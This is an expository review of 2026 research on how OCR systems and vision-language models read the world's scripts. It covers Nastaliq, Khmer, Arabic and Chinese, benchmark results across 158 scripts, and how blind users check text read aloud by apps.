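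Iqbal and colleagues use one of these methods, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Their recogniser shrinks each word to a height of 32 pixels and converts it into 64 lists of numbers, which researchers call features. Each list roughly describes one narrow vertical strip of the picture. For every strip, the recogniser scores 100 possible characters and a "blank". It then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, the English word "book" might come out as:

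b b – o o – o k → b – o – o k → book

The second blank keeps the two o's apart. Training the recogniser requires only an image and the correct text, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

CTC works most naturally when characters appear in the same order in the picture as in the stored text, which isn't true of every script. In किताब, the Hindi word for "book", the sign for the short *i* stands to the left of the *k*, but a computer stores it after the *k*. Devanagari's fused consonants can also look quite unlike their parts, as when क (*ka*) and ष (*ṣa*) combine into क्ष.

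Khmer stacks its characters. The word ធ្វើ ("to do") has one consonant with another beneath it, and a vowel sign with one part to the left and another on top. A vertical strip can therefore contain pieces of three characters. A recogniser can learn such combinations, but only if its training data includes enough examples of them.

The same may be true of Nastaliq. Three recognisers that worked on whole lines of Kashmiri had error rates of 41% to 79%, and Iqbal and colleagues attribute these errors to the sloping, overlapping words. They also cite work showing that whole-line recognition succeeds for printed Urdu, which slopes in the same way but has much more training data. So the overlap makes whole-line recognition harder but not impossible.

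In Arabic script, meaning often depends on small marks. The words بيت ("house") and بنت ("girl") differ only in the dots of the middle letter, which has two below in the first word and one above in the second. Blur, poor printing or shrinking the image can remove this difference. *Urdu Katib Handwritten Dataset* (2026) counts seventeen Urdu letters with dots and notes that the slope and overlap of the writing complicate where the dots go.

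The main difficulty with Chinese is the number of characters. A recogniser for Chinese chooses among thousands, while one for English chooses among roughly a hundred letters, digits and punctuation marks. Some Chinese characters are nearly identical, such as 己 ("self") and 已 ("already"), which differ in how far one stroke extends. Kargaran and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to replace rare Chinese characters with common ones that look similar.

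### How language habit helps and hurts

A vision-language model also converts the image into features, usually by dividing it into small square patches. It then writes the text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. The difference from CTC shows in how each system calculates probabilities:

CTC: P(strip labels | image) = P(label 1 | image) × P(label 2 | image) × …

Vision-language model: P(text | image) = P(piece 1 | image) × P(piece 2 | image, piece 1) × …

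After "Once upon a", a vision-language model is likely to output "time" even if the print is too faint to read. CTC recognisers also learn some common letter patterns, because they combine information from neighbouring strips of the image, but these patterns usually influence their output less.

This habit is useful when the print is poor. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested OCR systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from damaged microfilm. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median error rate of about 2%, compared with 5.7% for the best older program, DocTR.

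The same tendency can lead a system to replace the text on the page with more likely text. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave DeepSeek-OCR images of English text with scrambled words, and it turned "ayreadl" into "already". When they replaced the text with random letters, its precision fell from 88% to 20% at the setting that compresses images most, and from 98% to 62% at a more detailed one. PaddleOCR-v5, an older kind of program, lost only about 5 percentage points.

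Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Scrambling letters raised the median error rate of five vision-language models by 11 to 42 points, but that of two older programs by only 3 to 6. Reordering whole words had little effect, so the models seem to rely mostly on patterns within words.

Scrambled text may exaggerate this reliance. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) cautions that such text is unlike anything in the training data and may also disrupt how a model divides text into pieces. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities models gave to Greek text with and without the image. In one model, errors that were real words depended less on the image than ordinary misreadings did, which suggests the model was guessing, but in another model they depended on the image more.

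A more direct test is to strengthen a model's language habit and see what changes. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a small vision-language model trained to recover the language ability that such models lose when they learn to process images. It misread 11 of 50 nonsense strings, for example "PEAEC" as "peace", while a version with a weaker language habit misread 4.

Names and reference numbers resemble nonsense text in that the surrounding words do little to predict them. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, marked 5,209 names, dates and identifiers in the Uruguayan pages and counted how many each system transcribed exactly.

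| System | Kind | Places | People | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | Vision-language model | 90.7% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Chandra-OCR | Vision-language model | 91.0% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 4 | Vision-language model | 83.4% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| DocTR | Older program | 64.5% | 53.0% | 70.1% |
| Tesseract | Older program | 65.5% | 44.3% | 35.4% |

Gemma 4 was far better than DocTR at reading place names, which come from a small and familiar set, but worse at people's names and identifiers. Reliance on language patterns probably explains part of this, but not all of it, because Tesseract also did worse on people's names than on place names. Qwen 3.6 lost much less accuracy than the other models, so relying heavily on language patterns doesn't have to make a model bad at reading names.

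These percentages don't count invented names. Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models sometimes added invented names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. Where part of a page was unreadable, most of the models filled it with plausible words, which differed between models, although they were instructed to mark such places as illegible.

When reading less common languages, a model may fill in words from the wrong language. Surya, another vision-language model, often turned Spanish words into English ones when the print was ambiguous. Iqbal and colleagues suspected that a model first trained on Urdu would similarly replace unfamiliar Kashmiri words with Urdu ones, so they chose CTC, which has no separate language model. The three worst errors they examined in one test were all missing characters, with no Urdu or Arabic substitutions, but three errors are too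 few to confirm their suspicion.

### Codes and tokens

A system that recognises every shape still has to choose the right codes. The letter é can be a single code point or an *e* followed by a separate accent, and *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that OCR programs differ in which they use. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) gives the example of an Arabic word whose marks are stored in one order in one text collection and in the opposite order in another. The two versions look identical, but a computer treats them as different words. Unicode defines a standard conversion, called normalisation, that fixes both problems.

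Standard normalisation doesn't solve the problem for Khmer. *PrahokBART* (Kaing, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) shows three ways of typing ធ្វើ. One uses four code points. Another uses five, because some typists build the vowel from two signs that are easier to find on the keyboard. If the answer key has the first version and an OCR system returns the second, one code point is wrong and one is extra. Two errors against a four-code-point key give a CER of 50%, even though the word looks correct. Kaing and colleagues merged such versions using Khmer-specific rules.

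If the training data labels the same picture with different codes, a model has no way to learn which one to give. A search may also miss a word if the document stores it with different codes from the ones the user typed.

Some distinctions aren't visible on the page. The Russian abbreviation СССР (for the Soviet Union) looks like the Latin letters CCCP, but each letter has a different code point from its Latin lookalike. A system can choose correctly only by using the surrounding text, so it needs some learned expectations about language.

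Researchers can also remove too many distinctions. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026) treats several forms of the Arabic letter alef as one. This lowers the measured error rate by several points without changing the recogniser's output.

Vision-language models have a further problem because they write in tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list. The list comes from text that usually contains a lot of English, so an everyday English word is often a single token. Nisfer and colleagues point out that in scripts such as Tamil and Sinhala, tokens often split what a reader would see as one character.

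If a character isn't on the list, many models build it from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A Khmer code point takes three bytes in UTF-8, the most common encoding. The four-code version of ធ្វើ takes twelve, so a model without Khmer tokens could have to make twelve correct choices to write one short word. The first consonant, ធ, is E1 9E 92 in programmers' notation. If the model writes 93 instead of 92, it produces a different consonant, ន.

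Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to stop models from answering in the wrong script by allowing only tokens compatible with the script on the page. This left Qwen3-VL-2B with 4,197 tokens for Arabic and 769 for Greek, and it raised the median error rate by 0.1 points in Arabic and 75 points in Greek. The shorter Greek list may have lacked pieces needed for Ancient Greek's many accented letters. But the number of tokens isn't the only factor, because DeepSeek-OCR did much worse under the Arabic restriction than under the Greek one, although its Arabic list was about four times as long.

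The Kashmiri recogniser avoids the problem because each of its 100 characters is a separate choice.

### Scarce text and poor OCR

Scripts with little digital text tend to get poor OCR, and poor OCR keeps their printed books from becoming digital text. Kargaran and colleagues describe scanned books as a largely unused source of training data for such languages, but useful only with reliable OCR. Mahdi and Malik describe a "data deadlock" in Persian, where too little data leads to weak systems, which discourage people from paying for more data. Persian has more than 110 million speakers, so a large population is not enough to prevent this.

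Vision-language models may worsen this cycle because they need both images with correct transcriptions, to learn the shapes, and large amounts of ordinary text, to learn what usually follows what. If developers train a model on badly transcribed books, it may learn the errors as normal spelling.

None of these researchers measured how much of the shortage is due to poor OCR. People also type text directly into computers. Iqbal and colleagues built their system from typed Kashmiri and digital fonts, without transcribing any scanned pages by hand. It is therefore easier to build OCR for a language with some text online than for one that exists mostly on paper.

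### Hard shapes or scarce data?

Poor results on a script could mean that its shapes are hard to recognise or that systems were trained on too few examples of it. One way to separate the two causes is to train the same recogniser on equal amounts of data from different scripts. Al-azzawi, Barney and Liwicki (2026) did this with nine collections of handwriting in *Performance Gap Analysis between Latin and Arabic Scripts HTR*. The table shows the character error rate (CER) for four of them.

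| Handwriting | 100 training lines | 1,000 lines | 4,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30.6% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Urdu | 25.9% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| Norwegian | 29.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| English | 21.1% | 8.2% | 5.3% |

More data narrowed the gap between Arabic and English from 9.5 points to 4. Incorrect transcriptions also contributed to the broader gap between Arabic-script and Latin-script collections. With all the training data, using corrected versions of three Arabic-script collections reduced the average gap from 6.0 points to 4.4.

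The remaining gap suggests that the shapes matter somewhat. Confusion between similar-looking characters made up about 30% of the substitutions in the Arabic collection and 15% in the English one. But the pages also differed in age, condition and handwriting. With up to 2,000 training lines, the recogniser did better on modern Urdu than on historical Norwegian, although the Urdu script is more difficult.

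Complicated scripts also need more training data, though many of them have less. Al-azzawi and colleagues counted 82 character shapes in the Arabic collection and 50 in the English one, so the same amount of text contains fewer examples of each Arabic shape. The recogniser needed about 150,000 characters of Arabic to reach an error rate of 10%, compared with 34,000 characters of English.

A second approach is to keep the language the same and change the script. Kazakh is written mainly in Cyrillic, but some countries use Latin or Arabic letters. Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *KazakhOCR*, tested three vision-language models on all three scripts. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, had error rates of 5.3% in Cyrillic, 26.4% in Latin and 35.5% in Arabic.

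The models had probably been trained on little Kazakh in Latin script, which would explain the Latin result better than hard letter shapes would, since these models normally read Latin letters very well. The comparison between scripts is imperfect because software had converted the Latin text from Cyrillic, using some unusual accented letters, and the Arabic-script text came from a different source. Tesseract also did best in Cyrillic and worst in Arabic script.

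Ogham, an early Irish script with little text online, consists mostly of straight strokes along a line, yet the models that Kargaran and colleagues tested almost always answered in Latin letters. Japanese, which has a lot of text online, combines thousands of Chinese characters with two other sets of signs, yet the same models transcribed it better than Latin-script text on average. Scarce data therefore seems a more likely reason for complete failures than difficult shapes, which probably account for some of the smaller gaps.

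A cleaner experiment would use computer-rendered text, which Al-azzawi and colleagues suggest for future work. Researchers could render the same number of characters in each script, with equally varied fonts and clean pages, and train a new recogniser on each script. If error rates converged as they added data, scarce training data would be the main cause of the differences. If error rates for some scripts levelled off higher than for others, the shapes of those scripts would be harder for that kind of recogniser, however much text it had.

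## How well current systems read the world's scripts

The rendered text in GlotOCR Bench, released in April 2026, would suit the experiment just described, but Kargaran and colleagues used it to test existing models instead of training new ones. Their results are good evidence of what those models could read, but only indirect evidence of why.

### Fourteen models and 158 scripts

The Unicode standard covers 172 scripts. Kargaran and colleagues found usable text in 158 of them, mostly real sentences from the web and sites such as Wiktionary. Software drew each of the 16,375 samples on a white background, in a randomly chosen font that could display it, then made a second version that looked like a worn old page. Latin has 4,000 samples. Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Chinese characters have 400 each, and every other script has at most 100.

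The table shows the near-perfect rate (Acc@5) on the clean images for seven of the models. The last column counts the scripts in which a model transcribed more than half of the samples near-perfectly.

| Model | Latin | Nine middle-tier scripts | 148 other scripts | Scripts above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% | 22 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% | 23 |
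| HunyuanOCR | 85.3% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 4 |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 3 |

Across all fourteen models, the average fell from 87.6% for Latin to 60.0% for the middle tier and 2.3% for the rest. Kargaran and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which a model learns to read a script only after training on enough of it.

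The average for the 148 scripts combines very different results. Gemini scored above zero on 18 of them, with an average of about 63%, and got nothing near-perfect in the other 130:

(18 × 63.2% + 130 × 0%) / 148 ≈ 7.7%

Its score was 99% for Tamil, a bottom-tier script, but 68% for Thai and 61% for Hebrew, which are both in the middle tier. A script's tier is evidently only a rough guide to how well a model reads it. Using the best of the fourteen models for each script would raise the average only to about 9%, because in 129 of the 148 scripts no model transcribed even one sample near-perfectly.

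Gemini's average character error rate (CER) on the 148 scripts was 79%, so its near-perfect rate of zero was not the result of many near misses, such as sentences with an error rate of 6%. If its CER averaged 30% on the 18 scripts it could partly read, its average on the other 130 would be about 86%.

### Scripts in everyday use

Many of the 130 scripts are historical, such as Egyptian hieroglyphs and Linear B, an early script for Greek. Software that reads them would help scholars, but the results for living scripts matter to far more people. The table shows near-perfect rates for twelve living scripts, all from the bottom tier.

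| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | GPT-4.1 | Best of fourteen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 99% | 88% | 73% | 99% |
| Gujarati | 98% | 95% | 48% | 98% |
| Armenian | 97% | 93% | 1% | 97% |
| Georgian | 89% | 97% | 8% | 97% |
| Sinhala (Sri Lanka) | 74% | 89% | 1% | 89% |
| Odia (eastern India) | 82% | 0% | 4% | 82% |
| Tibetan | 19% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Bengali | 63% | 73% | 27% | 73% |
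| Thaana (Maldives) | 0% | 69% | 0% | 69% |
| Ethiopic (Ethiopia and Eritrea) | 19% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| Burmese | 32% | 13% | 0% | 32% |
| Khmer | 28% | 6% | 0% | 28% |

Each figure comes from 100 samples, so differences of less than about ten points may be due to chance. No model could read certain other living scripts, including N'Ko and Adlam in West Africa, Ol Chiki in India, Tifinagh in North Africa, and Cherokee.

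The models fail on different scripts, most likely because developers trained them on different ones. If difficult shapes were the main obstacle, the models would mostly fail on the same scripts. Gemini read Odia well and dots.ocr couldn't read it at all, while dots.ocr did much better on Tibetan. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scored 98% on Tamil and zero on Gujarati. GPT-4.1 almost never transcribed Armenian or Georgian near-perfectly, even though both are alphabets with separate printed letters, much like Latin.

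The high scores for Japanese, which the previous section used as evidence against the shape explanation, are weaker evidence than they seem. The fourteen models averaged about 93% on Japanese and 88% on Latin, but the Latin samples come from many languages, some with unusual letters, while the Japanese samples come from one language with a lot of text online.

Khmer and Burmese are more likely to have shapes that are hard for models to read, because no model did well on either script. Both stack characters, as in the Khmer example in the previous section. But they also have less text online than Japanese, so the low scores may reflect a lack of training data instead. Some of the Khmer errors may also be differences in encoding, which Kargaran and colleagues don't mention correcting for.

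Arabic has much more text online, and the models nearly always answered in Arabic letters, but the best model read only 63% of the Arabic-script samples almost perfectly. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to similar-looking letters, optional marks and the variety of languages that use the script. The samples include several of those languages, so the 63% doesn't measure how well the model reads Arabic alone. Kargaran and colleagues list KITAB-Bench, a 2025 test specifically for Arabic documents.

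### Output in the wrong script

When a model couldn't read a script, it usually returned text in another one. Averaged over models and scripts, 68.4% of the outputs were in the wrong script and 12.5% were in the right one. Another 13.1% were meaningless, such as long runs of digits or punctuation, and 6.0% were empty.

These averages count every script equally, so they mostly reflect results on rare scripts. A person who photographs a Russian or Korean page will seldom get text back in the wrong script. GPT-4.1's output was in the right script at least 98.8% of the time for Latin and for each of the nine middle-tier scripts.

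The models often replaced a script with a better-known relative, turning Gujarati into Devanagari, Coptic into Greek, and Syriac into Arabic. In other cases the output was in a very common script, with Latin, Arabic and Devanagari making up most of the substitutions. For Mongolian, Kargaran and colleagues name Arabic as the usual wrong answer in their discussion, but Chinese characters come first in their detailed results.

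dots.ocr returned nothing for 42.1% of the samples, and without it the average rate of silence would be about 3%. Five models were silent in 0.0% of cases. Silence is much safer than fluent text in the wrong script, because a user can tell that the reading failed. It also didn't come at the expense of accuracy, since dots.ocr tied for the best score on the 148 scripts. Its successor, dots.mocr, had the same score but was silent only 16.3% of the time and gave more wrong-script output. The tests don't explain why dots.ocr was silent so often, so it may not have been something its developers intended.

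A check for wrong-script output would still miss many errors. GPT-4.1 answered in the right script at least 98% of the time for Armenian, Sinhala, Tibetan, Ethiopic, Burmese and Khmer, but transcribed at most 1% of sentences almost perfectly. Such a check would accept nearly all of these transcriptions, and so might an employee who can recognise Khmer letters but can't read them.

Since GPT-4.1 often failed even when it identified the script, telling it the script should not help much. Kargaran and colleagues tested this by adding three hints to the prompt: the language, the script, and a list of the characters in the image. The list gave each character once, in Unicode order, so the list for the English word "book" would be *b*, *k*, *o*. They left out samples of fewer than ten characters, because such a list nearly gives away a short text. This left 149 scripts.

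The near-perfect rate rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It improved for 21 scripts, got worse for 3 and stayed the same for 125. Chinese characters gained the most, over 20 points, because the list rules out most of the common lookalikes that GPT-4.1 tended to choose. Cyrillic and Thai also improved noticeably, while Coptic and Old Italic, an ancient script, rose from almost zero to between 5% and 10%.

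For most scripts, then, GPT-4.1's problem wasn't having too many characters to choose from. A list of Cherokee letters is little use to a model that hasn't learned what each letter looks like. The experiment covers only one model, and it can't show whether the cause of this failure was too few examples or difficult shapes. The strict threshold may also hide smaller improvements, since the near-perfect rate would stay at zero even if the error rate fell from 60% to 20%.

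### Limits of the rendered test

An average over 148 scripts gives each script the same weight, so Tamil, with tens of millions of readers, counts as much as Psalter Pahlavi, an ancient Iranian script with one sample in the test. Sixty-eight scripts had fewer than 100 samples. The average is therefore a poor measure of how many people a model can serve, though it is a reasonable measure of how many scripts the model can read.

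Clean rendered text is easier to read than most real documents. Latin had 1,907 font families, but the median for the 148 scripts was one, so a model that did well on a script may have read only its standard digital font. Real books and signs vary more. On the worn-page versions, the near-perfect rates for Latin fell by 13.8% of their original value for GPT-4.1 and 19.7% for olmOCR-2. The relative losses were larger for less common scripts.

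Mongolian's score of zero may be too harsh, because the text was sideways. The scoring may also be too generous, because one of the versions of each transcription it uses omits combining marks, which in Hindi can include vowel signs. Kargaran and colleagues don't specify whether they also remove these marks from the correct text. If they do, a transcription with missing vowel signs might be scored as perfect.

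The choice of models probably matters more than these details. Neither of the two commercial models was its maker's strongest when the test came out, as Google already had Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI had GPT-5.2. Kargaran and colleagues set up an online leaderboard for further systems, and newer models may well read more scripts than the fourteen in the original test.

The test also left out traditional OCR programs, which may be able to read scripts that no vision-language model can. For example, olmOCR-2 transcribed only 4% of the Tamil samples near-perfectly, but Tesseract made few errors on rendered Tamil in the study by Nisfer and colleagues.

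### Printed and photographed documents

Systems that read real pages must handle tables, columns and poor lighting as well as recognise characters. For *MDPBench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 850 digital pages in 17 languages, including newspapers, textbooks, handwritten notes and comics. They printed each page or displayed it on a screen, then photographed it twice indoors and once outdoors, which made 3,400 images including the digital originals.

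Each page gets a score out of 100 that combines its text, tables, formulas and reading order. The text part measures how similar the transcription is to the correct text:

similarity = 1 − (character changes needed / length of the longer text)

Unlike the near-perfect rate, this measure gives partial credit. A transcription with 20% of its characters wrong scores about 80.

Li and colleagues tested 23 systems, seven of which are in the table. Their "non-Latin" group consists of Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai, and Chinese (simplified and traditional).

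| System | Nine Latin-script languages | Eight non-Latin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4 | 84.1 | 4.3 |
| dots.mocr | 81.7 | 79.2 | 2.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.2 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 61.1 | 14.1 |
| GLM-OCR | 78.7 | 54.3 | 24.4 |
| MinerU 2.5 | 63.0 | 27.4 | 35.6 |

Li and colleagues found an average drop of 14.0 points on non-Latin scripts across 23 open and commercial systems. Their summary incorrectly reports this as a 14.0% drop for open-source models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores, but dots.mocr, an open model, had the smallest drop. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had drops close to the average. Whether a system is open or commercial is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles non-Latin scripts.

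MinerU 2.5 provides some of the clearest evidence that training data affects accuracy more than the shapes of the characters do. Its developers trained it mainly on English and Chinese. It scored 72.9 on simplified Chinese and 68.8 on German, but 8.6 on Russian, although Cyrillic has only a few dozen letters and several look the same as Latin ones. A system that can tell thousands of Chinese characters apart should have no trouble with the shapes of Russian letters, given enough training examples.

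Comparisons between languages are less reliable, because the test documents differ for each language. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on Arabic (89.4) and Hindi (90.4) than on Spanish (83.4) or French (82.7). Its lowest score was 74.8, for Japanese, although nearly every model did very well on rendered Japanese sentences. Vertical text and busy layouts may have caused some of the difference.

Photographing a page lowered scores by an average of 17.8 points, more than the average drop from Latin to non-Latin scripts. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.4 on digital pages to 85.1 on photos, and GPT-5.2 from 85.6 to 63.0. The photo scores are more relevant to someone who photographs a letter with a phone.

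Some errors were typical of particular languages. In Hindi, models often kept the main letters and lost the vowel signs. In Russian, they returned Latin lookalikes for Cyrillic letters, and in Thai they inserted spaces into the middle of words. On two-column Arabic pages, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and dots.ocr often started with the left column instead of the right. dots.mocr also returned Chinese for some Vietnamese text, so models can output the wrong script even for text in Latin letters.

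AI systems drafted the answer key, which may have favoured some of the systems in the test. dots.ocr, PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3-VL produced the first transcriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro produced replacements when those three disagreed too much. People then corrected and checked the results. Any errors they missed would be more likely to match the output of these systems, or of related ones such as dots.mocr.

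All the non-Latin scripts that Li and colleagues tested are in the middle tier of Kargaran and colleagues' test. Both studies found moderate losses on those scripts, and the losses varied a lot between systems. The smaller gaps reported by Li and colleagues are not evidence that the same systems can read Khmer or Ethiopic.

### Real documents in 149 languages

*MORE* (2026), a test by researchers at Tencent, covers many more languages, and its results look more encouraging at first. The researchers collected over 20 million PDFs from the web and took one page from each of up to ten documents per language. Tencent's HunyuanOCR averaged 93.8 out of 100 for text similarity, and Google's Gemini 3 averaged 95.4.

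These averages mostly reflect Latin and Cyrillic, which account for 106 of the 149 languages. The best text score for Latin-script languages was 97.8, compared with 63.1 for a group labelled "Sanskrit", which combines 20 languages in Indian, South-East Asian and Tibetan scripts. Those 20 make up 13% of the languages but only 4% of the text passages (325 of 8,221). Six of them use Devanagari and account for 198 of the 325 passages.

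*MORE* has almost no text passages in the languages whose scripts models read worst in rendered text. It has pages in Amharic (which uses the Ethiopic script), Burmese, Sinhala and Tibetan but no text passages in any of them, and only five passages in Khmer. AI models proposed transcriptions, and people accepted them, corrected them or discarded passages they found ambiguous. The paper doesn't explain why so few passages were left in these languages. If reviewers discarded passages because the proposed transcriptions were too poor to correct, the test would have lost the passages that models read worst. That can't be the full explanation, though, because dots.ocr, one of the models that proposed transcriptions, reads rendered Sinhala quite well.

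The studies appear to conflict partly because they score errors differently. The table compares the results for dots.ocr in five languages whose scripts few other languages use.

| Language | Near-perfect rate on rendered text (Kargaran and colleagues) | Similarity on real text (*MORE*) | Real passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 97% | 82.9 | 54 |
| Telugu | 93% | 86.1 | 14 |
| Armenian | 93% | 60.2 | 31 |
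| Tamil | 88% | 79.2 | 10 |
| Khmer | 6% | 72.6 | 5 |

For Khmer, the figures of 6% and 72.6 are compatible, because a similarity of 72.6 means that more than a quarter of the characters were wrong, which is too many for a sentence to be near-perfect. Such a transcription might be enough to guess the subject of a document, but not to copy a name or an address.

The results for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 on Hindi show the same effect. In Kargaran and colleagues' test, it transcribed only 1% of the Devanagari sentences near-perfectly. In Li and colleagues' test, it got about 22% of the characters wrong on blocks of Hindi text cut from digital pages, a similarity of 78.

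dots.ocr read 93% of the rendered Armenian sentences with hardly any errors but got about 40% of the characters wrong in real Armenian documents. The scoring can't explain this difference. Old print, bad scans or unusual fonts could, but 31 passages are too few to tell. A high score on rendered text may not carry over to real documents.

The results for the Indian scripts are also consistent with the rendered test. The best similarity scores were 88.6 for Telugu and 82.3 for Tamil, and the best near-perfect rates on rendered text in these two scripts were high too, at 93% and 99%. The 7.7% figure is an average across all 148 scripts in the tier, and individual scripts can score far above it.

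*MORE* attributes the results on complex scripts partly to model size, suggesting that small models can't learn intricate shapes. Its own figures only weakly support this. HunyuanOCR, with about 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had the best overall score for the "Sanskrit" group, well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, which has 3 billion. The models' training data seems a better explanation.

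Tencent's model HunyuanOCR came first overall in *MORE*, which discloses that its authors work for Tencent. In the test by Li and colleagues, it scored 68.3, well behind dots.mocr (80.5) and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (78.3). The tests differ in many ways, so the lower score doesn't prove that *MORE* favours Tencent's model, but the independent ranking is safer to rely on.

### One language in three scripts

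A model may read a script well in one language and badly in another, so the claim "supports Arabic script" can mislead. In the Kazakh test by Gagnier and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL was not the only system that did worst in Arabic script. The table adds two other small open models and Tesseract to the results from the previous section. Each figure comes from 200 computer-generated images.

| System | CER, Cyrillic | CER, Latin | CER, Arabic script |
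|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 4.3% | 11.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.3% | 26.4% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 18.2% | 21.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 25.7% | 31.0% | 72.5% |

Gagnier and colleagues also asked the models to name the language. Qwen identified Kazakh every time in Cyrillic and 99.4% of the time in Latin script, but only 1.1% of the time in Arabic script. The other two models never identified it in Arabic script. The models usually mistook the text for Arabic, Persian or Kurdish. A model that misidentifies the text as Persian may output Persian letters and spellings instead of Kazakh ones, though the researchers did not test whether this caused the errors.

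Qwen got 90% of the words in Arabic-script Kazakh wrong, compared with 47.5% for Tesseract. A program that checks for wrong-script output would not flag Kazakh transcribed as Persian, because both languages can be written in Arabic script.

Tesseract had the lowest character error rate in all three scripts, but its text was not always the most usable. In Cyrillic, it got 30.3% of the words wrong, compared with 13.4% for Qwen, although Qwen made slightly more character errors. Qwen's errors must have been concentrated in fewer words, as one would expect from a model that was trained on the language and occasionally continues from the wrong place in the text or replaces a whole word. Qwen lost this advantage in Arabic script, where it seldom recognised the language.

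The images were artificial, and the models are small and no longer new, so current ones may do much better. The results matter most for Kazakh readers in China, Iran and Afghanistan, who write the language in Arabic script. A good score for Kazakh in Cyrillic would be little evidence that an app can read their books.

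## Blind users who rely on the description

Blind people who use visual assistance apps to read text aloud or describe the camera's view have to judge whether the answer is right from how it sounds and what they already know. When a model turns a page of Khmer into nonsense in Latin letters, they can't see that the output doesn't match the page, as a sighted person could.

Alharbi and colleagues studied how people do this by interviewing 26 people in the United States by video call in September and October 2023, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Twenty-five were totally blind, though 12 of them could perceive light, and one had low vision. All 26 used Seeing AI, and seven had also tried Be My AI, which was then open only to test users. The researchers asked participants to send three examples of app output beforehand, ranging from results they trusted to results they doubted.

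### Errors with other languages and cultures

Four participants reported the errors that Alharbi and colleagues describe as cross-cultural. One tried to read Korean text with Seeing AI and a similar app, Envision AI, and got nothing from either. Another, the owner of the Apsara shirt, was a native speaker of Khmer, which few apps supported.

A third participant had a Quran with the Arabic text and an English translation side by side. Seeing AI, which did not support Arabic, seemed to treat the script as random letters or a picture rather than skip it. It also failed to capture the English. The participant thought the Arabic had confused the app.

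The layout may also have contributed. Seeing AI had mixed up the recipe and the nutrition information on another participant's box of brownie mix, probably because it joined text that was on the same horizontal line. On a two-column page, that would place a piece of misread Arabic next to every line of English.

The fourth participant shopped at a small store that imports Mexican snacks and drinks. Finding the barcode on a product could take six minutes, and even then Seeing AI sometimes couldn't recognize the item. The imported goods were most likely missing from the product list where the app looks up barcode numbers, so the problem was probably not with its image recognition.

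Alharbi and colleagues classify another error as a formatting problem, but it seems to be partly cultural. Seeing AI read out a deadline in a work document, written 10/01 and meaning January 10, as October 1. The app followed the American order, with the month first, while the document put the day first, as most countries do. The researchers reverse the two formats in their explanation. A user who trusted the app would have been almost nine months late. An OCR test would probably have counted no error, because the app evidently recognized every digit.

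The researchers interpret such errors as misfitting, the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's term for a mismatch between a person and their surroundings, such as a wheelchair user at a building with only stairs. They argue that blind people misfit software built on sighted people's photos, and that those who want to read Khmer or buy Mexican snacks misfit it in a second way.

Gesu India, Grayson and colleagues (2026) note in *The ORBIT India Dataset* that photos taken by blind people are more often blurred, badly lit or missing part of the object. Dark lighting and partly hidden objects were also associated with CLIP's errors on photos from poor homes. A blind person in a poor household may therefore face both problems in the same picture, and each may make the other worse.

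### Checking without sight

Participants knew that the apps made mistakes, and most advised new users to experiment before relying on them. One tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Tests like this teach people how far to trust an app, but only for similar tasks. Someone who has successfully used an app to read English letters for a year still has no evidence of how well it reads Korean ones.

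Participants also corrected errors from context. When an app read out a web address ending in "dot corn", one participant knew it was "dot com", because OCR often confuses *m* with *rn*. This works when the output is close to something the listener knows. If the app returns text in the wrong script, as vision-language models usually do with scripts they can't read, the listener can't correct it this way. Vision-language models also tend to replace odd strings with real words, so their mistakes may be harder to notice than "dot corn".

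Touch and sound helped participants identify objects. One could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Another knew from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI had called it light blue. A third felt a package that an app had described as "possibly ice pop" and knew it was corn on the cob.

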